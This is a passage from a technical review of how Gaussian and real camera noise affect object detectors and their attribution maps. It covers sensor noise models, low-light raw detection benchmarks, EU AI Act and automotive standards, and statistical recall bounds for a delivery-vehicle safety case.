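| attention rollout | very high under JPEG compression | better |
| integrated gradients | almost none under noise | better |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | almost none under noise | no better |
| fixed blob at the centre | perfect | no better |

The stability and deletion tests used different samples. With an earlier version of the classifier, whether one family of methods appeared better or worse than the others depended on whether the removed regions were filled with blur or a flat average colour. Even so, the table shows that stability cannot substitute for faithfulness.

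### From classifiers to detectors

The main lesson from the classifier experiments is that an explanation can change while the output stays the same. This should also be true of detectors, because their backbones have the same kinds of layers. The stability of explanations probably also varies widely between detectors and between kinds of image, as it did for classifiers, so a score measured with a YOLO model on street scenes may not hold for another detector or for aerial images.

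An early version of the AI-image classifier labeled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no attribution method beat a random map on them. With the final version, which recognized more of the edits, 12 of 17 methods beat a random map on a larger set. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the network they explain. Strong noise could similarly weaken an object detector's response. If the detector barely responds to an object, removing parts of the image can't change its score much, so a good map is hard to distinguish from a bad one.

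The numbers measured on classifiers do not apply to detectors. A classifier always gives a score for the label being tested, but noise can delete a detector's box, move it or replace it with another. D-RISE compares boxes by their overlap, so moving the box can change the explanation map even if the detector still relies on the same pixels. RISE, the version for classifiers, does not compare boxes, so its good result in the tests by Anani and colleagues is only weak evidence about D-RISE.

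Grad-CAM's results on classifiers are a poor guide to ODAM for a different reason. The malware networks have the same gradient at every position, but a detector's score for one box depends mainly on a small part of the image. For small objects, ODAM has only a few local gradients to average, so its maps may be less stable than a classifier's Grad-CAM map at the same σ. Using a coarse map would not solve this, because a single square could cover the whole object.

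Segmentation networks might do better on this point because Seg-Grad-CAM sums class scores over a region, so random changes in the gradients of thousands of pixels could partly cancel. But neighbouring pixels share most of the network's features, so their changes may be similar and cancel less. Explaining the same object by its box score and by its mask at each noise level would measure the difference directly.

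## How well Gaussian noise stands in for real camera noise

Nearly all the experiments so far added noise to finished photographs. In a camera, noise arises at the sensor, and the software that turns the sensor's readings into a photograph then changes it. The noise in the photograph depends on brightness and spreads across neighbouring pixels, so tests at a range of Gaussian noise levels may overstate or understate how much accuracy a detector loses in low light.

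### From photons to a raw pixel value

Light reaches a pixel as separate photons, and their number varies by chance, which is called shot noise. If a pixel receives 100 photons per exposure on average, the actual count typically differs from that by about 10, because photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The circuits that read the pixel add read noise, even in complete darkness. An amplifier then multiplies the signal and most of the noise by the gain, which a camera raises in dim light.

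Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, combine these steps into the widely used Poisson-Gaussian model. If μ is the expected raw value of a pixel, then

variance = a·μ + b

Here a is the amount by which each photon raises the pixel value, and b is the variance of the read noise. Both grow with the gain. Plain Gaussian noise is the special case a = 0. Suppose a = 0.001 and b = 0.00001 on the 0 to 1 scale:

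| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value μ | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise variance, a·μ | 0.00001 | 0.00081 |
| Read noise variance, b | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0045 | 0.0286 |
| Signal divided by standard deviation | 2.2 | 28 |

The bright pixel has about six times as much noise as the dark one, but its signal is 81 times as strong, so it looks much cleaner.

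Yoshimura and colleagues measured a and b without special equipment. They photographed a colour chart 100 times in quick succession, computed each pixel's mean and variance over time, and fitted a straight line to the results. At each of three gains, the line explained at least 98% of the variation in variance. The 100 values at most pixels also passed a test for normality. Some dark pixels failed, apparently because their values fell on only a few whole numbers.

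Other cameras need a more detailed model. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) calibrates the noise separately for every sensitivity setting and for each of the sensor's four colour positions, whereas Yoshimura and colleagues found no significant difference between colours. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) adds banding (faint stripes from the readout) and rounding errors to the model for very dim scenes. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) calibrates every pixel individually because readout noise varies in strength across the sensor.

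### What processing does to the noise

Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so errors in nearby pixels become correlated. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of the four green values around it. If the errors in those four values are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the average has standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of them.

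Because of this correlation, shrinking an image removes less noise. Halving the width and height by area averaging would halve independent noise, but it reduces the green channel's noise by only 31% after this kind of demosaicing. A test that adds independent noise at full resolution before shrinking the image can therefore understate how much noise reaches the detector.

The camera's own denoising removes much of the remaining grain, but it can also remove the object. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that denoising can erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas. A Gaussian sweep does not reproduce this damage because it only adds grain on top of the underlying detail.

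Next, a tone curve brightens the dark parts of the picture. If the curve is roughly a square root, the dark pixel in the table moves to about 26 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, with noise of about 6 steps. The bright pixel moves to about 230, with noise of about 4 steps, so the dark pixel is now the noisier of the two.

Finally, the camera rounds the values to 8 bits and usually applies JPEG compression, which discards fine variations more readily than coarse ones. Rounding matters most in dark scenes. If a scene uses only the lowest 1% of the sensor's range, a 14-bit raw file records it with about 164 brightness levels, but an 8-bit picture has only about 26, even after a square-root curve. Chen and colleagues show a dark photograph in which the structure of a seat's backrest is recognizable in the raw data but barely visible in the camera's 8-bit picture.

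### Where the simple model is fair

The tone curve is also a reason to use plain Gaussian noise. With a square-root curve, shot noise has a standard deviation of about √a/2 at every brightness, which in the example is 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Constant noise therefore describes a finished, moderately lit photograph better than it describes the raw data, provided that the camera has not denoised the photograph heavily. The approximation fails in deep shadows, where read noise dominates, and near white, where pixels saturate.

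Shrinking a large photograph by a factor of four or more also makes its noise more like the simple model. Each new pixel averages many old ones, which brings the errors closer to a normal distribution. Averaging also removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels if it extended over only a pixel or two, but coarse blotches and stripes remain.

The model's single setting also makes results easy to reproduce and compare. If the tester knows a camera's noise parameters, software can convert its noise to nearly constant strength, as Makarichev and colleagues did for Poisson noise. For the Poisson-Gaussian model, a suitable transform is

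f(x) = (2/a)·√(a·x + 3a²/8 + b)

After this transform, the noise in both example pixels has a standard deviation of about 1. *YOND* (2025) uses such a transform to clean raw images with a denoiser trained on plain Gaussian noise.

*Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) explains, however, that no single transform fits the whole picture if the camera has already brightened some areas more than others, for example to correct dark corners. The transform is also less useful for testing detectors than for denoising, because a detector usually receives the finished photograph, in which demosaicing and compression have already mixed the errors.

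### How much noise is realistic

Counting photons gives an independent check on the view of Makarichev and colleagues that σ = 50 is unrealistic. With a square-root tone curve and only shot noise, a white pixel must have detected about (255/2σ)² photons:

| σ (0 to 255) | PSNR | Photons in a white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 dB | 650 |
| 10 | 28 dB | 163 |
| 25 | 20 dB | 26 |
| 50 | 14 dB | 6 or 7 |
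| 97 (ImageNet-C level 5) | 8 dB | about 2 |

At σ = 50, the camera would record only a handful of photons per pixel, even in the brightest parts of the scene. A short exposure in near darkness can produce this much noise, and with read noise it would occur at somewhat higher photon counts. But most cameras would denoise such a picture before a detector received it. Makarichev and colleagues are therefore right about ordinary photographs, though σ = 50 can still occur in amplified raw data.

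Even noise of σ = 50 at full resolution can be mild by the time it reaches the network. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 to 640 pixels wide by area averaging would reduce independent noise from σ = 50 to σ = 8.

Test photographs already contain some noise. If an image has noise of σ = 5 and the tester adds σ = 10, the total is √(5² + 10²), or about 11. The difference from 10 is small, but it grows if the software brightens shadows afterwards.

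### Simulating darkness before processing

A more realistic test adds noise to the raw data and then runs the camera's normal processing. Yoshimura and colleagues derived how to do this for images that already contain noise. To simulate a fraction p of the original light at the same gain, the program multiplies the raw values by p and adds Gaussian noise with

variance = p(1 − p)·a·μ + (1 − p²)·b

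To simulate half the light, the program adds noise with variance 0.25·a·μ + 0.75·b. The darkened image keeps a quarter of its original variance, so the total is a·μ/2 + b, the same as in a real exposure with half the light. The program uses the observed pixel value in place of μ because the true μ is unknown.

Order also matters when a test combines motion blur and noise. A simple test should blur the image before adding noise, because blurring a noisy image smooths its read noise, whereas real camera shake does not reduce read noise.

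Yoshimura and colleagues tested whether this realism helps a detector. They trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly in ordinary light, and tested it on 2,800 very dark or high-contrast images, about half of them with strong camera shake. During training, they randomly varied brightness, contrast and colour. They processed the images with a simple tone curve.

| Where and how the training images varied | AP on difficult images |
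|---|---|
| after the tone curve | 19.3 |
| before it, no noise added | 40.9 |
| before it, noise added as if the originals were clean | 43.5 |
| before it, allowing for noise already present | 44.6 |

Realistic brightness accounts for most of the gain, and realistic noise adds 3.7 points. The first row probably understates ordinary augmentation, because Yoshimura and colleagues had tuned its settings for a different, more elaborate processing pipeline. Varying the images after that pipeline gave an AP of 45.2. The effect of noise is easier to interpret because the lower three rows use the same processing. Those 3.7 points are a modest but useful gain on images that differ from the training data in much more than noise.

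The NRTK software can simulate a sensor, given its read noise, dark current (charge that builds up without light), exposure time and the number of electrons a pixel can hold. The values in its tutorial are estimates or guesses for an unknown drone camera, so a developer should replace them with measurements from the actual product.

### Day, night and bad weather

Recorded images are a harder test of whether synthetic results carry over. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested it on day and night images. They repeated the experiment with training images repainted in the style of artworks, which had helped with synthetic corruptions.

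| Training images | Share of AP kept on COCO-C | AP by day | AP by night | Share kept at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 50% | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| ordinary and repainted | 59% | 30.0 | 22.5 | 75% |
| repainted only | 66% | 24.0 | 16.8 | 70% |

Adding repainted images helped on both tests, which supports the use of synthetic corruptions. But the gain at night was only one point, which variation between training runs could explain. The detector trained on repainted images alone, however, kept the largest share of its AP on the synthetic images and the smallest share at night.

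Headlights, glare, motion blur and unfamiliar colours also affect night images, so the 8.5-point drop is not due to noise alone.

Faster R-CNN's AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Michaelis and colleagues warn that many images labeled "rainy" show only wet roads, so the small drop in rain is weak evidence of robustness to rain.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares segmentation models' results on synthetic corruptions with their results on ACDC, a set of street scenes recorded in adverse conditions. Mean performance on the two was strongly correlated, so synthetic tests can help to choose between models. The correlation doesn't show that the losses are equally large, however. Agreement also varied with the type of corruption, and an average over many corruptions can predict real conditions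 better than Gaussian noise alone.

### Detectors on raw and low-light images

Recent work on raw images shows how much the processing matters. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of preparing raw data for a detector. One of their tests used PascalRAW, with RetinaNet as the detector and simulated dark exposures:

| Processing before or inside the detector | AP, normal light | AP, simulated dark | Points lost |
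|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.7 | 80.3 | 7.4 |
| conventional software pipeline | 88.1 | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| InvISP, a neural network pipeline | 85.4 | 70.9 | 14.5 |
| RAW-Adapter, a trainable pipeline | 88.7 | 82.5 | 6.2 |
| ILLRAW, a new input stage for the detector | 88.7 | 84.7 | 4.0 |

The loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.5 points for the same simulated darkness, so a camera's noise level alone isn't enough to predict a detector's accuracy. The simulation is also fairly simple, as Chen and colleagues note that its method considers only Gaussian and Poisson noise.

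On LOD, a set of low-light photographs, RetinaNet scored 62.3 with ILLRAW, 59.4 on the camera's own pictures, 58.5 on raw data and 54.4 with the conventional software pipeline. The test set has only 430 images, so the smaller differences mean little.

A third dataset, AODRaw, contains images recorded in several conditions. On finished photographs, the detector Cascade R-CNN had an AP of 21.0 in normal conditions, 16.1 in low light, 15.7 in rain and 14.4 in fog. Rain and fog reduced AP at least as much as low light did, although different scenes in each group may explain part of this.

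Other recent studies use raw sensor data. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which applies 17 kinds of corruption to raw data, including changes in light, weather and blur. *Dark-ISP* (2025) reports that a small trainable pipeline improves detection on three low-light raw datasets. It attributes part of the difficulty with ordinary images to lost bit depth and to noise that processing introduces.

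Real low-light noise and Gaussian noise seem to harm networks in a similar way. Chen and colleagues found that noise in dark photographs causes fine-scale disturbances in a network's internal features and weakens its response to objects. This happens partly because a standard ResNet shrinks its feature maps by keeping one position in four, without averaging. Adding a simple smoothing filter where the maps shrink reduced the disturbances and improved segmentation in low light. A Gaussian sweep can reveal this weakness even if its σ values don't match a particular camera's noise.

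### When the camera is faulty

Some failures only look like noise. The project page *real word corruptions* lists 16 simulated faults: five in the camera, such as a damaged sensor or focus motor, eight in the image processor, and three in the electronics that store and transfer the picture. Becker and colleagues included nearly all of them in COCO-Degradation.

| Simulated fault | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 |
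|---|---|---|
| damaged CMOS sensor | 23.1 dB | 14.3 dB |
| damaged bad-pixel correction | 23.5 dB | 9.1 dB |
| damaged white balance | 29.9 dB | 27.3 dB |
| broken sensor | 19.1 dB | 19.1 dB |
| memory fault | 17.8 dB | 7.1 dB |

Images from the damaged CMOS sensor span roughly the same PSNR range as the first four levels of Gaussian noise, but equal PSNR doesn't imply equal harm to the detector. The damaged sensor does not get worse gradually, and Becker and colleagues found abrupt failures among these faults that conventional corruptions don't represent well. A developer can't predict such failures from a smooth curve of AP against σ, so each fault needs its own test.

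### Checking a sweep against recorded images

Testing with Gaussian noise at a range of levels is suitable for comparing detectors under controlled fine-grained noise, finding where accuracy starts to fall, and checking whether a new software version has become more sensitive to noise. Gaussian noise can also approximate the noise of a specific camera in moderate light, if its σ matches the noise at the network's input. Testing for the effects of night driving, heavy in-camera denoising, strong compression or hardware faults requires recorded images or a simulation of the specific process.

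Paired photographs allow a direct check of the approximation. Chen and colleagues recorded 2,230 pairs of the same scenes in low and normal light, with a label for every object. A developer could do the same with the product's own camera:

1. Photograph still scenes with a long and a short exposure, and label the objects in the clean, long-exposure pictures.
2. Run both through the product's normal processing, match their overall brightness and measure the PSNR at the network's input.
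3. Add Gaussian noise to the clean pictures until they have the same PSNR, then compare the detector's AP on the recorded and the synthetic noise.

If the two scores agree across several light levels, the sweep is a reasonable substitute for that camera's noise. If AP is lower on the recorded pictures, a likely cause is correlated noise or detail lost in processing, and the next step is to add calibrated noise to the raw data. Taking the two exposures one after the other works only if nothing moves, so moving pedestrians and vehicles need separate recordings in the dark.

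## Using noise tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a driverless delivery vehicle can cross a factory yard without an unacceptable risk of hitting someone. Narrower claims about the brakes, the speed limit and the pedestrian detector support the main one, and each needs its own evidence. A noise sweep can support a claim such as "the detector finds enough pedestrians in the noise that this camera produces at dusk", but it provides no evidence about fog, dirt on the lens or worn brakes.

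### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires systems classed as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings, which would cover camera noise. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks, where certified bounds are more relevant. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both requirements as resilience against disruptions of performance and examines the difficulty of applying them.

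Article 15 sets no noise level and no minimum AP or recall. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves developers to justify their own figures. Under Article 9, developers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling it, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. A developer who runs a sweep before picking a limit that the detector meets would not satisfy the requirement to define thresholds in advance.

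Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the developer tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. For a detector, the instructions could give the range of light levels or noise in which the stated recall holds. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can notice anomalies, interpret its output and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. It mentions interpretation tools as one example of what could help them, but doesn't require heatmaps.

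These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as identifying people by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. If a developer sells at least one unit before the relevant date, further units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly.

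Many products that use object detectors will never come directly under Article 15. For products in Section B of Annex I, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws of each sector. Section B covers cars, drones and, since the July amendment, machinery, which includes many industrial robots. The European Union intends those laws to adopt corresponding requirements, and the Commission has to do so for machinery by August 2028. Medical devices remain in Section A, so Article 15 can apply directly to a network that outlines tumours.

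### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. A detector that misses a pedestrian because of ordinary sensor noise is a typical case, whereas a damaged sensor falls under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should look for conditions that trigger such failures, set acceptance criteria, and search for dangerous situations they had not thought of. A noise sweep tests one condition the manufacturer already knows about, so it contributes little to that search.

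ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it is safe, and monitoring after release.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Applicants have to define the conditions in which a model will operate, then verify that the model is stable under small changes to its input and robust in adverse conditions. EASA also asks for explanations, both for the engineers who develop or investigate a system and for the people who use it.

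None of these documents sets a general noise level or an AP threshold. A single number would make little sense, because the same detector could be safe in a slow vehicle with a second sensor and dangerous in a fast vehicle without one.

### From a sweep to a claim

The delivery vehicle shows how a developer can choose the numbers. It drives at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

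5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 6.7 metres.

The detector therefore has to find people before they come within about 7 metres. The developer decides to test it on pedestrians between 7 and 15 metres from the camera, during the yard's permitted working hours. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 15 metres is 68 pixels high in the image. The score should exclude results for more distant people, who appear smaller, because those results aren't relevant to this hazard.

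The developer sets the noise range by measuring the camera's noise. This involves recording still scenes in the yard, from the brightest to the dimmest permitted light and with the camera both cold and warm, and subtracting one frame from the next at the network's input size. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √2. Subtraction cancels any pattern that is the same in every frame, so the developer has to check for such patterns separately. If σ is at most 12 on the 0 to 255 scale in 99% of the frames, the standard sweep levels of 0, 5, 7, 10 and 14 cover this range with a small margin. Real noise is not exactly Gaussian, so the developer should confirm the result on recorded images.

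The most relevant score is recall at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, because a missed pedestrian is the hazard. AP could stay the same while the vehicle began to miss people.

The recall limit depends on the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a person is in the vehicle's path 100 times a year and the detector misses 5% of these people. If a laser scanner fails to stop the vehicle in one of every 1,000 of those misses, the expected number of collisions is 100 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. For a fleet of 100 vehicles, that is one every two years. The calculation assumes that the detector and the scanner fail independently, which may not be true in heavy rain.

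Whether one collision every two years is acceptable is a value judgement rather than a technical question. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring accuracy always involves such judgements, because the choice of measure determines which errors count most and who bears the risk. Lowering the detector's threshold would protect pedestrians better but also make the vehicle stop unnecessarily more often.

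A limit on recall therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, or a detector that reported people everywhere would pass. The limit on false alarms can be much harder to verify. At 10 frames per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 frames. If every false alarm stops the vehicle and the developer allows one such stop per shift, showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit takes about 860,000 independent frames without a false alarm, far more than the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set. Requiring a detection in several frames before braking would relax the limit for each frame, but the vehicle would react more slowly.

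The complete claim could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | delivery vehicle in one yard, at most 5 metres per second |
| People counted | at least partly in the vehicle's path, 7 to 15 metres away |
| Noise | σ up to 14 at the network's input, with this camera and its normal processing |
| Measure | recall at the vehicle's fixed confidence threshold |
| Limit | at least 0.95, with 95% confidence, at every tested noise level |
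| Second limit | at most one unnecessary stop per shift |

The developer can test the noise levels in rising order and stop at the first failure. The claim then covers only the levels that passed, and the risk of wrongly including a level stays at 5% without further correction. This works only if the developer fixes the order in advance. To cover noise between two tested levels, the developer must also assume that recall doesn't dip there.

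### When 194 out of 200 is not enough

Suppose the detector finds 194 of 200 pedestrians at σ = 14. Its measured recall is 0.97, above the limit of 0.95, but a detector with a true recall of exactly 0.95 would find at least 194 in about 12% of such tests by chance.

The one-sided 95% lower bound takes this luck into account. It is the recall r at which a result of 194 or better would have a probability of only 5%:

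Σ C(200, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 194 to 200

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k pedestrians out of 200. The solution is about 0.94, so the test has not shown that recall is at least 0.95, nor has it shown that the detector is unsafe. If the detector had found 388 of 400 pedestrians, the measured recall would be the same, but the lower bound would be 0.952 and the claim would hold.

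The developer should therefore choose the size of the test by how likely a good detector is to pass it. This table assumes a required recall of 0.95 and independent pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing if true recall is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 200 | 4 | 28% |
| 400 | 12 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

With 200 pedestrians, a detector that comfortably meets the requirement would still fail the test almost three times out of four. Testing new versions until one passes does not solve this. If a developer tests ten versions with a true recall of exactly 0.95, each on 200 new pedestrians, the chance that at least one passes is nearly one in four, so the safety case should list every attempt.

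Pedestrians in the same photograph are not independent, because they share its light, its background and often their distance from the camera. A rough correction divides the number of pedestrians by

1 + (m − 1)·c,

where m is the number of people per photograph and c is the correlation between their results. If the 200 pedestrians come from 50 photographs with four people each and c is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 125 independent ones. The lower bound then falls to about 0.93. Five noisy copies of one photograph don't count as five photographs either.

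Bootstrapping whole photographs accounts for such groups automatically but works badly when misses are rare. If the detector missed nobody, every resample has a recall of 1 and the interval has zero width, even for a test of ten people. The formula above gives a more realistic bound if the developer tests one pedestrian from each of many separate scenes.

### From single frames to whole encounters

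The vehicle's camera captures each pedestrian in many frames. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle takes 1.6 seconds to go from 15 metres away to 7, so a camera running at 10 frames per second gives the detector 16 chances to detect the person. Safety depends on whether the detector misses all of them, or so many that the vehicle brakes too late.

Recall per frame does not answer this. Consider two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in about 5% of frames:

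- Detector A misses at random, so it almost never misses the same person 16 times in a row.
- Detector B never finds 4% of people, perhaps because their dark coats blend into the background, and misses the others at random in 1% of frames. It fails in 4% of encounters.

Noise could make a detector miss a person briefly or for many frames in a row. Most sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so a person whose detection score is close to the threshold may disappear in one frame and return in the next. But a detector that needs fine detail to recognize someone may fail for as long as noise hides that detail, even though the noise keeps changing.

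Testing this requires video with random noise drawn separately for each frame. Reusing the same random noise throughout a clip would make random misses persist artificially, but a fixed sensor pattern should stay the same from frame to frame. The developer then counts the encounters in which the detector finds the person too late. Each encounter counts as one result, however many frames it contains, so by the table above, a claim about 95% of encounters requires testing at least 59 encounters, and preferably several hundred.

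### Noticing noise outside the tested range

A claim for σ up to 14 is useful only if the vehicle can detect when the noise is stronger. The detector's output is a poor guide, because later software receives the same output when heavy noise has hidden everyone as when the yard is empty.

The monitor that Becker and colleagues published in February 2026 checks the image instead. A small additional network turns the detector's internal features into a short list of numbers that gives the image's position on a learned map of image damage. Training applies the same chain of distortions to two different photographs and pulls their positions together, while pushing differently damaged images apart, so the map reflects the damage rather than the scene. An image's score is its distance from the average position of clean training images. The user sets the alarm threshold on clean images to get a chosen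 rate of false alarms. The monitor leaves the detector unchanged and adds 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 that YOLOv10-m needs.

The monitor recognizes Gaussian noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9% at all five ImageNet-C levels (guessing would give 50%). For the milder "White Noise" family, which starts at a σ of about 8, the AUROC was 98.4% at the weakest level. The monitor had trained on distortions from the White Noise family, so the ImageNet-C result is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar software.

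Mixed corruptions were harder to detect. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 5% of clean images, the YOLOv10-m version missed 26% of the mildly damaged images and 9% of the severely damaged ones. Catching 95% of the mildly damaged images would have raised false alarms on 57% of the clean ones. Even 5% is a lot for a vehicle, since at 10 frames per second it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Software could average the score over several frames, but Becker and colleagues tested only single images.

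In real bad weather, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 91% across three driving datasets, and from 72% to 97% after training with simulated weather. For light snow it was 51% without that training, no better than guessing.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the monitor can measure *how much* noise there is. For ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, the average distance from the clean reference tended to fall as the noise grew stronger (rank correlation −0.90). For "White Noise" it rose at every level. The developer in the example needs an alarm at σ above 14 and none at σ = 10, where the detector has passed its test. The "White Noise" result suggests that this may be possible for σ between about 8 and 24, but the published threshold separates clean images from damaged ones and would probably trigger an alarm in both cases. For noise alone, the camera's gain and exposure settings might be a simpler signal.

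The monitor is also only a rough guide to lost accuracy. Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's AUROC for each of 24 distortions at five levels with the mAP that YOLOv10-m lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the distortions that were easier to recognize generally did more harm. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because the AUROC is near its maximum for many distortions whose effects on mAP differ greatly. They describe the score as a warning that conditions have changed, and note that the detector does well on some damaged images and fails on some clean ones.

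A safety case can include such a monitor by estimating how often it misses excessive noise. Suppose the noise exceeds the tested range 2% of the time and the monitor recognizes 90% of those periods, after which the vehicle slows to walking pace. The monitor then misses excessive noise 0.2% of the time. Even if the detector found nobody during those periods, the share of missed people would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, provided that people are no more likely to be in the yard then. The 90% figure has to come from tests with the vehicle's own camera, and Becker and colleagues warn that a change of camera may require a new threshold.

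### Attribution maps as safety evidence

Andres and colleagues study a workspace that a person shares with a robot arm. They argue that companies hesitate to use detectors in such places partly because nobody can see how the detectors reach their results, and that explanations should help users understand a detector and eventually trust it. In its guidance, EASA similarly asks for explanations suited to each audience.

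Trust is a weak argument in a safety case, however, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Article 14 of the AI Act warns of this tendency. The evidence is also limited, since the shared-workspace dataset has 96 images, 18 of them for testing.

Attribution maps are better used to find faults during development. Suppose the maps for many pedestrians highlight the painted stripes of a crossing. The developer can then collect images of people away from crossings and measure recall on them. If recall drops, the detector needs better training data. The coloured-dot experiment by Petsiuk and colleagues shows that D-RISE can reveal this kind of dependence. In the safety case, the evidence is the recall away from crossings, and the map only explains why the developer measured it.

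Critics doubt that maps are reliable even for this purpose. In 2022, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on models deliberately trained to rely on misleading signals. The explanations mostly failed to reveal a signal when the user did not already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution methods also pointed to a misleading signal that the model did not use. A map that shows no misleading signal is therefore poor evidence that the detector does not rely on one.

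Some researchers object to relying on explanations at all. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly. Her argument is strong for tabular data, where simple models often do as well as opaque ones, but no simple model currently rivals neural networks at finding pedestrians in photographs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, writing about medicine in 2021, recommended testing a system's performance thoroughly instead of relying on explanations of single decisions. Their advice suits detectors well, because developers can directly measure how many pedestrians a detector misses.

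Noise tests of the maps don't change this assessment. A detector that mistakes a poster for a person may produce the same heatmap at every noise level, so a stable map doesn't show that the detection is correct. Missed pedestrians are the most important error here, and maps provide the least information about them because a missed pedestrian usually has no map.

A changed map also cannot yet serve as a usable alarm. Suppose 3% of detections are wrong, and the map changes noticeably for 80% of wrong detections and 30% of correct ones. Of 1,000 detections, 24 wrong and 291 correct ones would trigger the alarm, so more than 90% of alarms would be false. The 30% is not pessimistic, since one of the concept models changed its main explanation for at least 29% of its correct answers under the mildest noise. No published test has measured these rates for an object detector.

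Maps can still help after an accident or a near miss, when investigators have the recorded frames and enough time to run D-RISE with thousands of masks. Investigators could use the maps to form a hypothesis about why the detector gave a person a low score, then test it on new images.
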